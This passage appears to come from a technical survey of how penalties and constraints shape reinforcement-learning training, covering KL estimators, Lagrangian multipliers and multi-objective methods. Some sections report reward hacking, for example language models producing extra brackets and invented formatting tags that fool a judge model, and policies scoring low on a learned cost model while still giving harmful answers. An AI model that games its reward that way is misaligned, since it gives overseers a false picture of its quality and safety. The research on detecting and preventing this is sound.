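Every penalty prevented the worst results. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, penalties on actions left the policy performing about as well as it did at the start, while the occupancy penalty allowed real improvement. Designers would need to know the true reward to pick the best coefficient this way, but the occupancy penalties also did well over a wider range of coefficients.

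Penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions for a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, but not for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. An occupancy penalty is harder to implement, because a second network must estimate how much the visited states have changed. If it uses KL, it also doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, since Kwa and colleagues' result covers KL penalties on occupancy too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

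### When the code applies a different penalty

So far, the penalty in the formula has been the one that training applies. In practice the two can differ, because a program can't sum over every possible answer and has to estimate the KL divergence from the answers it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

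K1 = −log ρ
K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimates have the correct average. But training follows the gradient, which depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity the algorithm directly minimizes.

Adding K1 to the loss produces a penalty with no average effect on the updates, even though the objective is sound. The expected gradient is the sum of π(y) × ∇log π(y) over all outputs, which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. The probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero. The program still reports the right KL divergence, but the penalty adds only noise to the updates, however large β is.

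Adding K3 to the loss is the usual choice in GRPO. Its gradient belongs to a different penalty, the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which Shah and colleagues call the forward KL. This mainly charges the policy for abandoning what the reference model would do. In the exploit example, the best policy under it maximizes approximately

p + β log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the exploit would have a probability of about 90%, compared with 2% under the penalty that the designers intended.

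Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient, as long as the answers come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, with K1 or K3 placed in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. K1 in the loss often made it unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. A program checked the answers exactly, so these results concern stability and general ability more than reward hacking.

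### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Developers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards needs a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, included one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some later work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. It also corrects the K3 estimate of the KL divergence so that its gradient is unbiased.

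Without a KL penalty, if every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0, any policy that is always correct is optimal, even one that gives the same solution every time. With a small penalty weight β, the optimal policy is close to the reference model restricted to its correct answers, so it keeps their variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends viewing the penalty as a way to choose a target distribution.

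The penalty can also keep large training runs stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing it when training a trillion-parameter model caused catastrophic failure. The program that generated answers and the program that computed updates assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, and the gap grew without limit. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a KL penalty stabilized training on answers from older versions of the policy. But in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the model was rewarded for its own certainty, a penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse only moderately.

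Whether the KL penalty helps against reward hacking seems to depend on the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward came from either an exact check or another small language model acting as a judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

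| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from exact checks, the KL penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy. When the reward came from a judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. Ackermann and colleagues trained without a regularizer and saw answers full of extra brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge.

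This contrasts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. Accuracy peaked early in the unregularized run with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the damage. But Ackermann and colleagues also stopped every run early in a test on general instructions, based on its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter model still won 52.8% of its comparisons with the KL penalty and 44.2% without any regularizer. They tuned the penalty strength, β, for each model size, and results with a poorly chosen β could be worse.

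### Alternatives to a fixed reference model

A simple alternative is to reset the reference model to the current policy periodically. In theory, this should be the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so the best policy after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets gave better summaries than any fixed β they tried. A 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not benefit. Since both approaches have the same optimum, the difference must come from the path that training takes.

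Their explanation is that reward hacking tends to occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in the answer causes a large change in the score. Towards the end of each round, training settles into flatter regions, where the reward model turned out to be more accurate. Gradient regularization steers training towards such regions directly by penalizing the squared size of the policy gradient, and it needs no reference model. In one experiment, it raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

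Gradient regularization also reduced crowding out between ordinary reward terms. In the experiments with exact checks, the models received one reward for correctness and an easier one for format. Without regularization, the smaller model mostly optimized the format reward and solved fewer problems. With gradient regularization, it solved more, but its formatting was slightly worse. Something similar happened on a harder set of mathematics problems scored only on correctness. Between steps 250 and 1,000, unregularized training raised accuracy on the easiest fifth of the questions from 87.0% to 87.9% but lowered it on the hardest fifth from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

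Ackermann and colleagues' theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, neither of which fits language models well. They also acknowledge that a proxy could have flat regions where it is consistently wrong. Gradient regularization might then lead the policy into those regions, and a small gradient during training would be a misleading sign that the proxy is accurate.

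## Do Lagrangian constraints hold when the reward is strong?

A fixed KL penalty has less influence on the policy as the reward grows. A Lagrange multiplier should compensate by rising for as long as the policy violates its limit. In theory, a stronger reward therefore leads to a larger multiplier, and the policy still ends up within the limit. In practice, training can still lead to constraint erosion, in which violations grow or recur even though the constraint is still in the objective.

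### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a limit on each. With a single cost, the designers want the policy with the highest expected reward J_R(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For any given λ, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm changes the policy to raise L at the current λ. Then it updates the multiplier, using the rule given in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software package:

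λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier reacts. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the SafePO package, combines the reward and cost advantages as (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from becoming huge as λ rises. At λ = 9, for example, the reward gets a tenth of the weight and the cost nine tenths.

Suppose the delivery robot may have at most 0.5 collisions per shift. Driving fast brings 10 deliveries and 1 collision, and driving carefully brings 8 deliveries and none. As long as the robot drives fast, it exceeds the limit and the multiplier λ rises. Once λ passes 2, careful driving has the higher total. If each delivery were worth 10 points instead of 1, a fixed penalty of 2.1 would no longer deter fast driving, which would score 97.9 against 80. A multiplier would keep rising until it reached 20. The set of policies that respect the limit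 doesn't depend on the reward, so the right answer stays the same.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a case where Lagrangian constraints worked. Early in training, the controller followed power demand closely but broke its temperature limits. As the Lagrange multipliers rose, it learned to stay within the limits and to follow demand when it could. Small fixed penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 left the violation costs high.

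### What the theory guarantees

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never lower than the best reward within the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term of L. The smallest value of D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between the two is the duality gap.

For the robot, L is 10 − 0.5λ under the fast policy and 8 + 0.5λ under the careful one. The higher of the two is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 9. Choosing between the policies by coin toss before each shift also gives an average of 9 deliveries, with exactly 0.5 collisions, so the gap is zero. If the robot couldn't randomize, its best policy within the limit would be the middling one, with 8.8 deliveries. The bound would still be 9, so the gap would be 0.2.

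*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. Because the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits, which makes the dual bound exact.

A neural network can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that this costs little if it comes close. Suppose that in every state the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε. The gap is then at most

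(B₀ + λB) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and both bounds equal to 1, the gap is at most 0.3 for a multiplier of 2 and 2.1 for a multiplier of 20. The guarantee is therefore weaker when a constraint needs a large multiplier.

A separate convergence result shows that the alternating updates bring D(λ) close to the best achievable reward, but it assumes the learning algorithm nearly maximizes L at every λ, which is hard to check for a large network. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policy networks only output an average action and perhaps a variance, so they can't represent arbitrary policies. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when an exact planner maximized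 L and shrank more slowly when the agent took single gradient steps. When the policy had to treat each large block of the map as a single state, the agent failed to learn a successful route.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the policy has to perform well under the worst of several possible sets of transition probabilities. The gap disappears only when the probabilities are known.

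### Penalties that arrive late

The zero-gap theorem concerns the best possible solution and doesn't limit the number of violations before training reaches it. Suppose an untrained robot has 5.5 collisions per shift, 5 more than its limit. With a step size of 0.01, each update adds 0.05 to the multiplier, so it takes 40 updates to rise from 0 to 2. If deliveries were worth ten times as much, the multiplier would have to reach 20, which would take 400 updates. The stronger reward doesn't change the final solution here, but it makes the period of violations ten times as long. That period would be longer still if collisions became less frequent along the way, because the multiplier would then rise more slowly.

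A larger step size shortens the delay but can cause overshoot. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier reaches 2 after only 4 updates. If the policy needs another 20 updates to learn careful driving, and collisions stay at 5.5 until then, the multiplier rises to 12. A careful robot is 0.5 below the limit, so the multiplier then falls by only 0.05 per update. It takes 200 updates to get back to 2, and the robot drives more carefully than necessary during them. OmniSafe also warns that a large step size or initial multiplier can lead to low reward, while small ones may allow violations.

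*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that proofs of convergence have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. The policy may therefore break the limit over many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

They also propose a way to make the balance independent of the reward's units, and *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) uses it in its experiments. The program rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient before combining them, so the two have equal influence on the update when λ = 1. Multiplying every reward by ten then makes the update ten times as long but doesn't change its direction, so the multiplier doesn't have to rise any further.

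### Why the multiplier oscillates

At λ = 2, the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them earn the same penalized reward. When λ is slightly below 2, the robot learns to drive fast and exceeds its collision limit, which raises λ. Once λ is slightly above 2, the robot learns to drive carefully and λ falls again. Collisions may average 0.5 per shift over the whole of training, but the final policy could be the fast one, which has twice the permitted number.

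Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. The best constrained policy always maximizes L at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximize it too, and knowing the multiplier doesn't help tell them apart. The researchers ran the standard method on their monitoring robot, which has to divide its time between regions. In one cycle, the multiplier for a region passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. In the meantime, the robot neglected the region and the multiplier kept rising.

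Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. A delivery robot using this method would keep a running count of its collisions, drive carefully while it was over the limit, and speed up again when it was under. They prove that the method meets its limits on average over time, with a loss of reward proportional to the step size. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. The robot still alternates between policies that would each be wrong if used permanently.

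### Attempts to damp the oscillation

Much of the evidence on constrained training comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced it and compared simple Lagrangian methods with Constrained Policy Optimization, a more complicated algorithm designed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every update. According to Stooke and colleagues, the simple methods did as well or better.

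The simple methods still oscillated. Stooke and colleagues explain this by treating the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and such a controller reacts late and overshoots. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which depends on the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds when the cost is rising:

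λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × rise in cost)

With K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.01 and a violation of 5, the multiplier rises to 1.05 at the first update (ignoring the derivative term), compared with 0.05 using the integral term alone. When the violation ends, the proportional part disappears immediately, which limits the overshoot. In a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the PID method greatly reduced violations and made the cost swing less.

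Later results are less favourable to PID. Spoor and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of the benchmark. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the usual gradient update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. The table shows the number of settings in which the average cost over ten runs exceeded the limit at the end of training.

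| Multiplier | Settings over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 of 16 | 27% |
| Gradient update | 4 of 16 | 11% |
| PID update | 7 of 16 | 175% |

The largest excess was in a navigation task, where the PID method had an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. It also earned more than three times as much reward as the gradient update, which stayed within the limit. The PID settings may explain the excess. Spoor and colleagues used a single configuration, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that rate, the multiplier takes almost 600 updates to rise by 1 when a policy is 17.5 above its limit, and each run had only about 1,750 rounds of training.

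Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In one running task with a cost limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have been well over the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. No method was consistently best, even within the same task.

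Carefully chosen fixed multipliers can do well. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an adaptive multiplier with a fixed value chosen on training tasks. The two average returns were within 10% of each other in all five environments.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method treats everything that makes the cost drift, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. It also starts the limit at the policy's current cost and tightens it gradually. The table shows how often policies broke the limit during training on a task in which a simulated race car drives to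 goals.

| Learning algorithm | Gradient update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's behaviour, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse older data. ADRC helped DDPG and TD3 very little here, but on a task where a car pushes an object, TD3's violation rate fell from 70.5% with PID to 40.6% with ADRC.

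Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%. This matches a single comparison, using PPO on the race-car task at the best of three control settings, where the violation rate was 79.3% with PID and 20.4% with ADRC. The gradual limit accounts for part of the benefit. At a middle setting, ADRC's violation rate was 33.1% with the gradual limit and 65.4% without it. In tests of the final policies on a simulated swimmer, those trained with ADRC still broke the limit 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% for PID.

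### Making the compromise the best policy

The augmented Lagrangian addresses the tie itself by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. Let p be the probability that the delivery robot drives fast on a given shift. At λ = 2, the ordinary Lagrangian is

8 + 2p − 2(p − 0.5) = 9

for every p, so nothing favours one policy over another. With a quadratic penalty of strength ρ, it becomes

9 − (ρ/2)(p − 0.5)²

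which has a single maximum at p = 0.5, the coin toss. (This form holds while λ + ρ(p − 0.5) is at least zero.) The square applies to the average violation, so no reward for individual events could have the same effect.

The quadratic term also helps while the multiplier λ is still too low. If λ is only 1, driving fast on every shift maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian. With ρ = 5, the best choice is p = 0.7, which violates the constraint by 0.2. The method then adds ρ times the violation to λ, raising it from 1 to exactly 2. Real training is slower, since the policy doesn't reach its optimum between updates.

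*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses the same idea. It reports that existing methods that reuse old data kept returning to high-reward, high-risk policies because their multipliers oscillated. With the quadratic penalty, the paper's method met the safety thresholds on every task tested.

### Limits on averages

Even a perfectly enforced limit on average collisions may allow the outcomes designers fear. A limit of 0.5 collisions per shift allows a robot to have no collisions on 99 shifts and 50 on the next. It also allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that counts as 500 collisions. At λ = 2, that risk lowers the robot's score by only 1 point per shift on average, so taking it raises the Lagrangian if it brings more than one extra delivery. Because the algorithm is then optimizing its objective correctly, designers who want to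 prevent this have to limit something else, such as the probability of a violation or the average number of collisions in the worst few percent of runs.

Another option is to set a limit for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single multiplier makes policies too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. The paper uses a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state. This worsens instability, however, because a network that raises the penalty too much for one hazard also raises it in nearby safe states. Later training can also erase penalties that the policy still needs.

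Zhang, Yang and colleagues' method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty and calculates a target for each state's multiplier, then trains a multiplier network to match these targets. It updates the multipliers every 200 policy steps. In eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, ALaM combined high returns with low costs more consistently than methods with a single multiplier, a PID controller or an ordinary multiplier network. When the researchers replaced the targets with the usual gradient updates, oscillations increased.

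The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since the penalty around each obstacle rose as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. The convergence proof makes strong assumptions, though, including that the cost is a convex function of the policy. In the experiments, the researchers also relaxed the strict safety limit slightly to avoid excessive caution.

Separate multipliers for each state and action may not always be necessary. *EigenSafe* (2025) says that its multiplier should in theory depend on both, but in its experiments a single multiplier grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

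### Underestimated costs

All these methods need an estimate of the cost, and optimization tends to find actions whose costs are underestimated. Suppose the robot can choose between ten shortcuts that save equal time. Each causes one collision per shift, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.23 collisions per shift on average. If the robot takes that shortcut, it seems to be well within its limit of 0.5 but has twice as many collisions as the limit allows.

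If the program updates the multiplier using collisions it has counted, the collisions caused by the mistake soon raise λ. But some methods use the same learned estimate to guide the policy and to decide whether the multiplier should rise. In the standard method described by *SGPC* (2026), for example, one cost network does both. An underestimate can then steer the robot towards a short cut and lower the penalty for taking it. ALaM trains two cost networks and uses the higher of their estimates, which reduces the problem but can't correct an error that both networks share.

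### Capped multipliers and impossible limits

Software often caps the multiplier to keep training stable. Spoor and colleagues, for example, capped it at 100 for the PID method. With a cap, a strong enough reward can defeat the constraint, just as it can with a fixed penalty. If the robot's multiplier can't go above 1.5, fast driving will always be the best policy, because deterring it takes a multiplier of 2. A cap of 10 would be enough when deliveries are worth 1 point but not when they are worth 10.

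Without a cap on the multiplier, an impossible limit can crowd out the main reward instead. Suppose the designers allow no collisions at all, but people walk into the robot 0.1 times per shift even when it is parked. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.001 at every update and never comes down. After 100,000 updates it reaches 100, and under SafePO's formula the reward has less than 1% of the weight. The robot would learn to give up almost any number of deliveries to avoid people. In Paternain and colleagues' analysis, a limit that no policy can meet corresponds to an infinite multiplier.

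A multiplier that keeps rising while violations continue is a useful warning. It could mean that the limit is impossible to meet, that the reward for breaking it is very strong, or that the policy hasn't yet had time to adapt. Designers can test the first possibility by training a policy only to minimize the cost and checking whether it meets the limit.

### Constraints for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the Lagrangian method to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained a reward model on human judgments of how helpful answers were and a cost model on separate judgments of how harmless they were. The cost model assigned positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to safe ones. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maximize the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

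After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new data between rounds, including prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

They also compared the method with fixed reward shaping, which subtracts a constant multiple of the cost from the reward. Low weights favoured helpfulness to the detriment of safety, and high weights did the reverse. Intermediate weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. The zero-gap theorem implies that the right fixed weight has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, so the adaptive multiplier's advantage probably comes from how training proceeds or from the small number of weights tested.

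A chatbot, like a robot, can meet a limit on average cost and still sometimes act dangerously. If nine harmless answers have a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Making the harmless answers even blander would lower the average further and leave room for additional dangerous answers. The cost model is also a learned proxy, so a policy can reduce its estimated cost by producing harmful answers that the model scores as harmless.

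In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues use constraints to prevent overoptimization. When training combines several reward models, raising each one's score improves the answers only up to a threshold, which they call a proxy point. Their method uses multipliers to stop each reward from going past its proxy point, so a reward that reaches it loses influence instead of continuing to dominate the updates.

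The rewards are correlated, so the right threshold for one depends on the others, and designers have to find the proxy points jointly. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a search that does this within a single training run. The search still needs an independent measure of answer quality, and if that measure is wrong, the constraints will hold the rewards at the wrong levels.

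## Do methods that avoid fixed trade-offs protect secondary goals better?

Methods that avoid fixed trade-offs often protect secondary goals better, but designers still have to choose other numbers. Lagrangian methods find the penalty weight during training, but the designer must still set the limit and may not know how safe the system can be. Other methods rank the goals, strictly or with some leeway, or make each further gain on a goal count for less. Any of these can protect a goal that a weighted sum would sacrifice. They can also let a different term dominate, which may make the agent too cautious or too brief to do its job.

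### Strict priority

A lexicographic order ranks policies by the first goal and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The table applies several such rules to the delivery robot. As before, careful driving brings 8 deliveries and no collisions per shift, middling driving brings 8.8 and 0.5, and fast driving brings 10 and 1.

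| First goal | Leeway on the first goal | Policies that qualify | Choice on the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest collisions | None | Careful | Careful |
| Fewest collisions | 0.5 collisions | Careful, middling | Middling |
| Most deliveries | None | Fast | Fast |
| Most deliveries | 1.1 deliveries | Fast | Fast |
| Most deliveries | 1.2 deliveries | Middling, fast | Middling |
| Most deliveries | 2 deliveries | All three | Careful |

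If avoiding collisions has strict priority, with no leeway, careful driving ranks highest even when each delivery is worth a million points. But suppose the careful robot hits someone once in 10,000 shifts, while a robot that barely moves makes 1 delivery per shift and never hits anyone. Strict priority ranks the robot that barely moves higher, even though that means 70,000 fewer deliveries for each collision avoided.

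Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) turn this ordering into learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. One version estimates each action's value separately for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value on the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then narrows them down using the second reward, and so on. The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates almost never tie exactly.

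With finitely many states and actions, this converges to the right policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, which designers generally can't know in advance. For a larger τ, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), because the policy can lose up to τ at every step. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1, a hundred times τ.

A policy-gradient version improves the first reward, then maximizes the second while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the first within τ of the level it has reached. Training determines the limit in this constrained problem, so the method suits designers who want a system to be as safe as possible but can't specify how safe that is. The method doesn't guarantee safety during training.

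Skalse and colleagues compared these algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times in three simulated environments. In a cart-and-pole task, the value-based version earned more reward than the other safer methods and about as much as algorithms that ignored safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, the policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

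The third task was driving through a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. No method learned to avoid collisions any better than a random driver, but the agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here by moving on to the second goal, which is a generous description when the task is driving. Avoiding collisions had absolute priority but almost no influence on the result, because the agents couldn't learn to do it.

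### Priority with slack

Designers can also put the task first but accept a limited loss on it to serve other goals. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this approach for harms that are undesirable but not dangerous, such as a robot dirtying a rug while it pushes a box across a room. The slack δ is the largest loss of expected task reward designers will accept. In each state, the robot may take any action whose task value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best, and it chooses the one with the least expected harm.

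In the delivery example, a slack of 1.2 selects the middling policy, which no weighted sum could do. (If the robot can randomize, driving fast on 40% of shifts is better still, with the same 8.8 deliveries and only 0.4 collisions.) But the selected policy can still change abruptly with the slack. A slack of 1.1 has no effect, and designers who picked it might think they had protected people in the corridor when they hadn't.

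Saisubramanian and colleagues use an algorithm to calculate the minimum slack needed to avoid side effects completely. It finds the best policy for the task, disables every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best policy again. The minimum slack is the difference in task reward between the two policies, which is 10 − 8 = 2 for the delivery robot. If the robot can't finish the task without the disabled actions, the algorithm returns infinity and the designers have to choose a slack themselves.

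The researchers tested the method on a box-pushing task and on a driving task in which going fast through puddles splashes pedestrians. Avoiding side effects typically required a slack of no more than 15% of the expected task cost. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value tended to reduce side effects, and the task took only slightly longer.

A weighted sum did poorly in the same tests when the agent had to learn the penalty from feedback. With a perfect model of the penalty, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result, so much of its disadvantage came from errors in the learned penalty. Slack also can't help an agent that doesn't perceive the problem. When the researchers hid the floor surface from the box-pushing agent, it had trouble learning where pushing did damage.

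Within the slack, reducing the side effect has absolute priority over the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which giving up 25% of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up 50% removes the penalty. Their algorithm gives up 50%, although many people would consider that a bad trade-off.

### Why logarithms favour balance

Concave utilities convert each goal's total into a score that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. The scores are then added, with no goal ranked above another.

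Suppose the delivery robot divides a 10-hour shift between delivering parcels, which earns 2 points an hour, and clearing obstacles from the corridors, which earns 1. If it delivers for x hours, the linear total is

2x + (10 − x) = 10 + x

which is highest at x = 10, so the robot never clears the corridors. With logarithms, the total is

log(2x) + log(10 − x)

and its slope is 1/x − 1/(10 − x). This is zero at x = 5, so the robot spends five hours on each job. At nine hours of delivery and one of clearing, a little more clearing is worth nine times as much as the same amount of extra delivery. The higher pay for deliveries makes no difference, because log(2x) is just log x plus a constant.

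Weights still matter when they multiply the logarithm. Doubling the weight on log(2x) moves the best split to 6.7 hours of delivery and 3.3 of clearing. But no finite weight reduces clearing to zero, because the value of an extra minute of clearing grows without limit as clearing time approaches zero. Using log(x + 1) instead avoids infinite values at zero but loses this guarantee. If the scores are w log(x + 1) and log(11 − x), the robot stops clearing altogether once w reaches 11.

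The function has to apply to the total reward for each goal. If a designer takes the logarithm of each parcel's reward separately, the objective is still linear, and ten parcels are worth ten times as much as one. The agent may also need to track how much reward it has already collected for each goal, because that determines which goal it should work on next.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several concave functions. The most successful, SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently:

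f(x) = log(x + 1) for gains
f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses

The penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size, so losing 3 points on one goal scores about −19. Offsetting that would take a gain of nearly 200 million points on another goal. But this depends heavily on the units. If the designers divide every reward by ten, a gain equivalent to 4.2 of the original points offsets the same loss.

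### Concave scores against thresholds

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which first brings side effects to an acceptable level and then maximizes task performance. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes in four small grid worlds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. A score that the agents never received measured what the designers wanted. In one grid world, for example, the quickest way to the goal leads through doors, and this score penalized leaving them open.

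The table gives this score after training. Two columns show what happened when the researchers multiplied the side-effect signal by 100 or by 0.01.

| Grid world | Sum | Sum, signal × 100 | SFELLA | Threshold | Threshold, signal × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 17.3 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 |
| Pushing a box (Sokoban) | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | −4.0 |
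| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 |

With the original signal, the threshold method matched or beat the others in nearly every case, and SFELLA failed only at Sokoban. But the plain sum matched the threshold method once side effects had 100 times the weight, so its earlier failures came from the weight, not from adding the goals together. The threshold method also depended on scale. Its designers had tuned the threshold to the original signal, and when the signal was a hundredth as large, the agent neglected side effects in three of the four worlds.

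Concavity made more difference in a task where an agent moves between food and drink. Each step at the food source adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink, while each step at the drink source adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food. The sum of food and drink grows fastest at the food source, by 0.01 per step, even though drink keeps falling. The linear-sum agent settled on one resource. The SFELLA agent spent about 57% of its time at the drink source and 11% at the food source, which kept both totals positive.

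A concave function can also flatten too early. The researchers added a gold source and tested an agent with an exponential function that levels off for gains. Even with gold at its highest value, this agent spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps there. The SFELLA agent, whose logarithm keeps rising, spent 258 steps there.

### Turning down the task reward in danger

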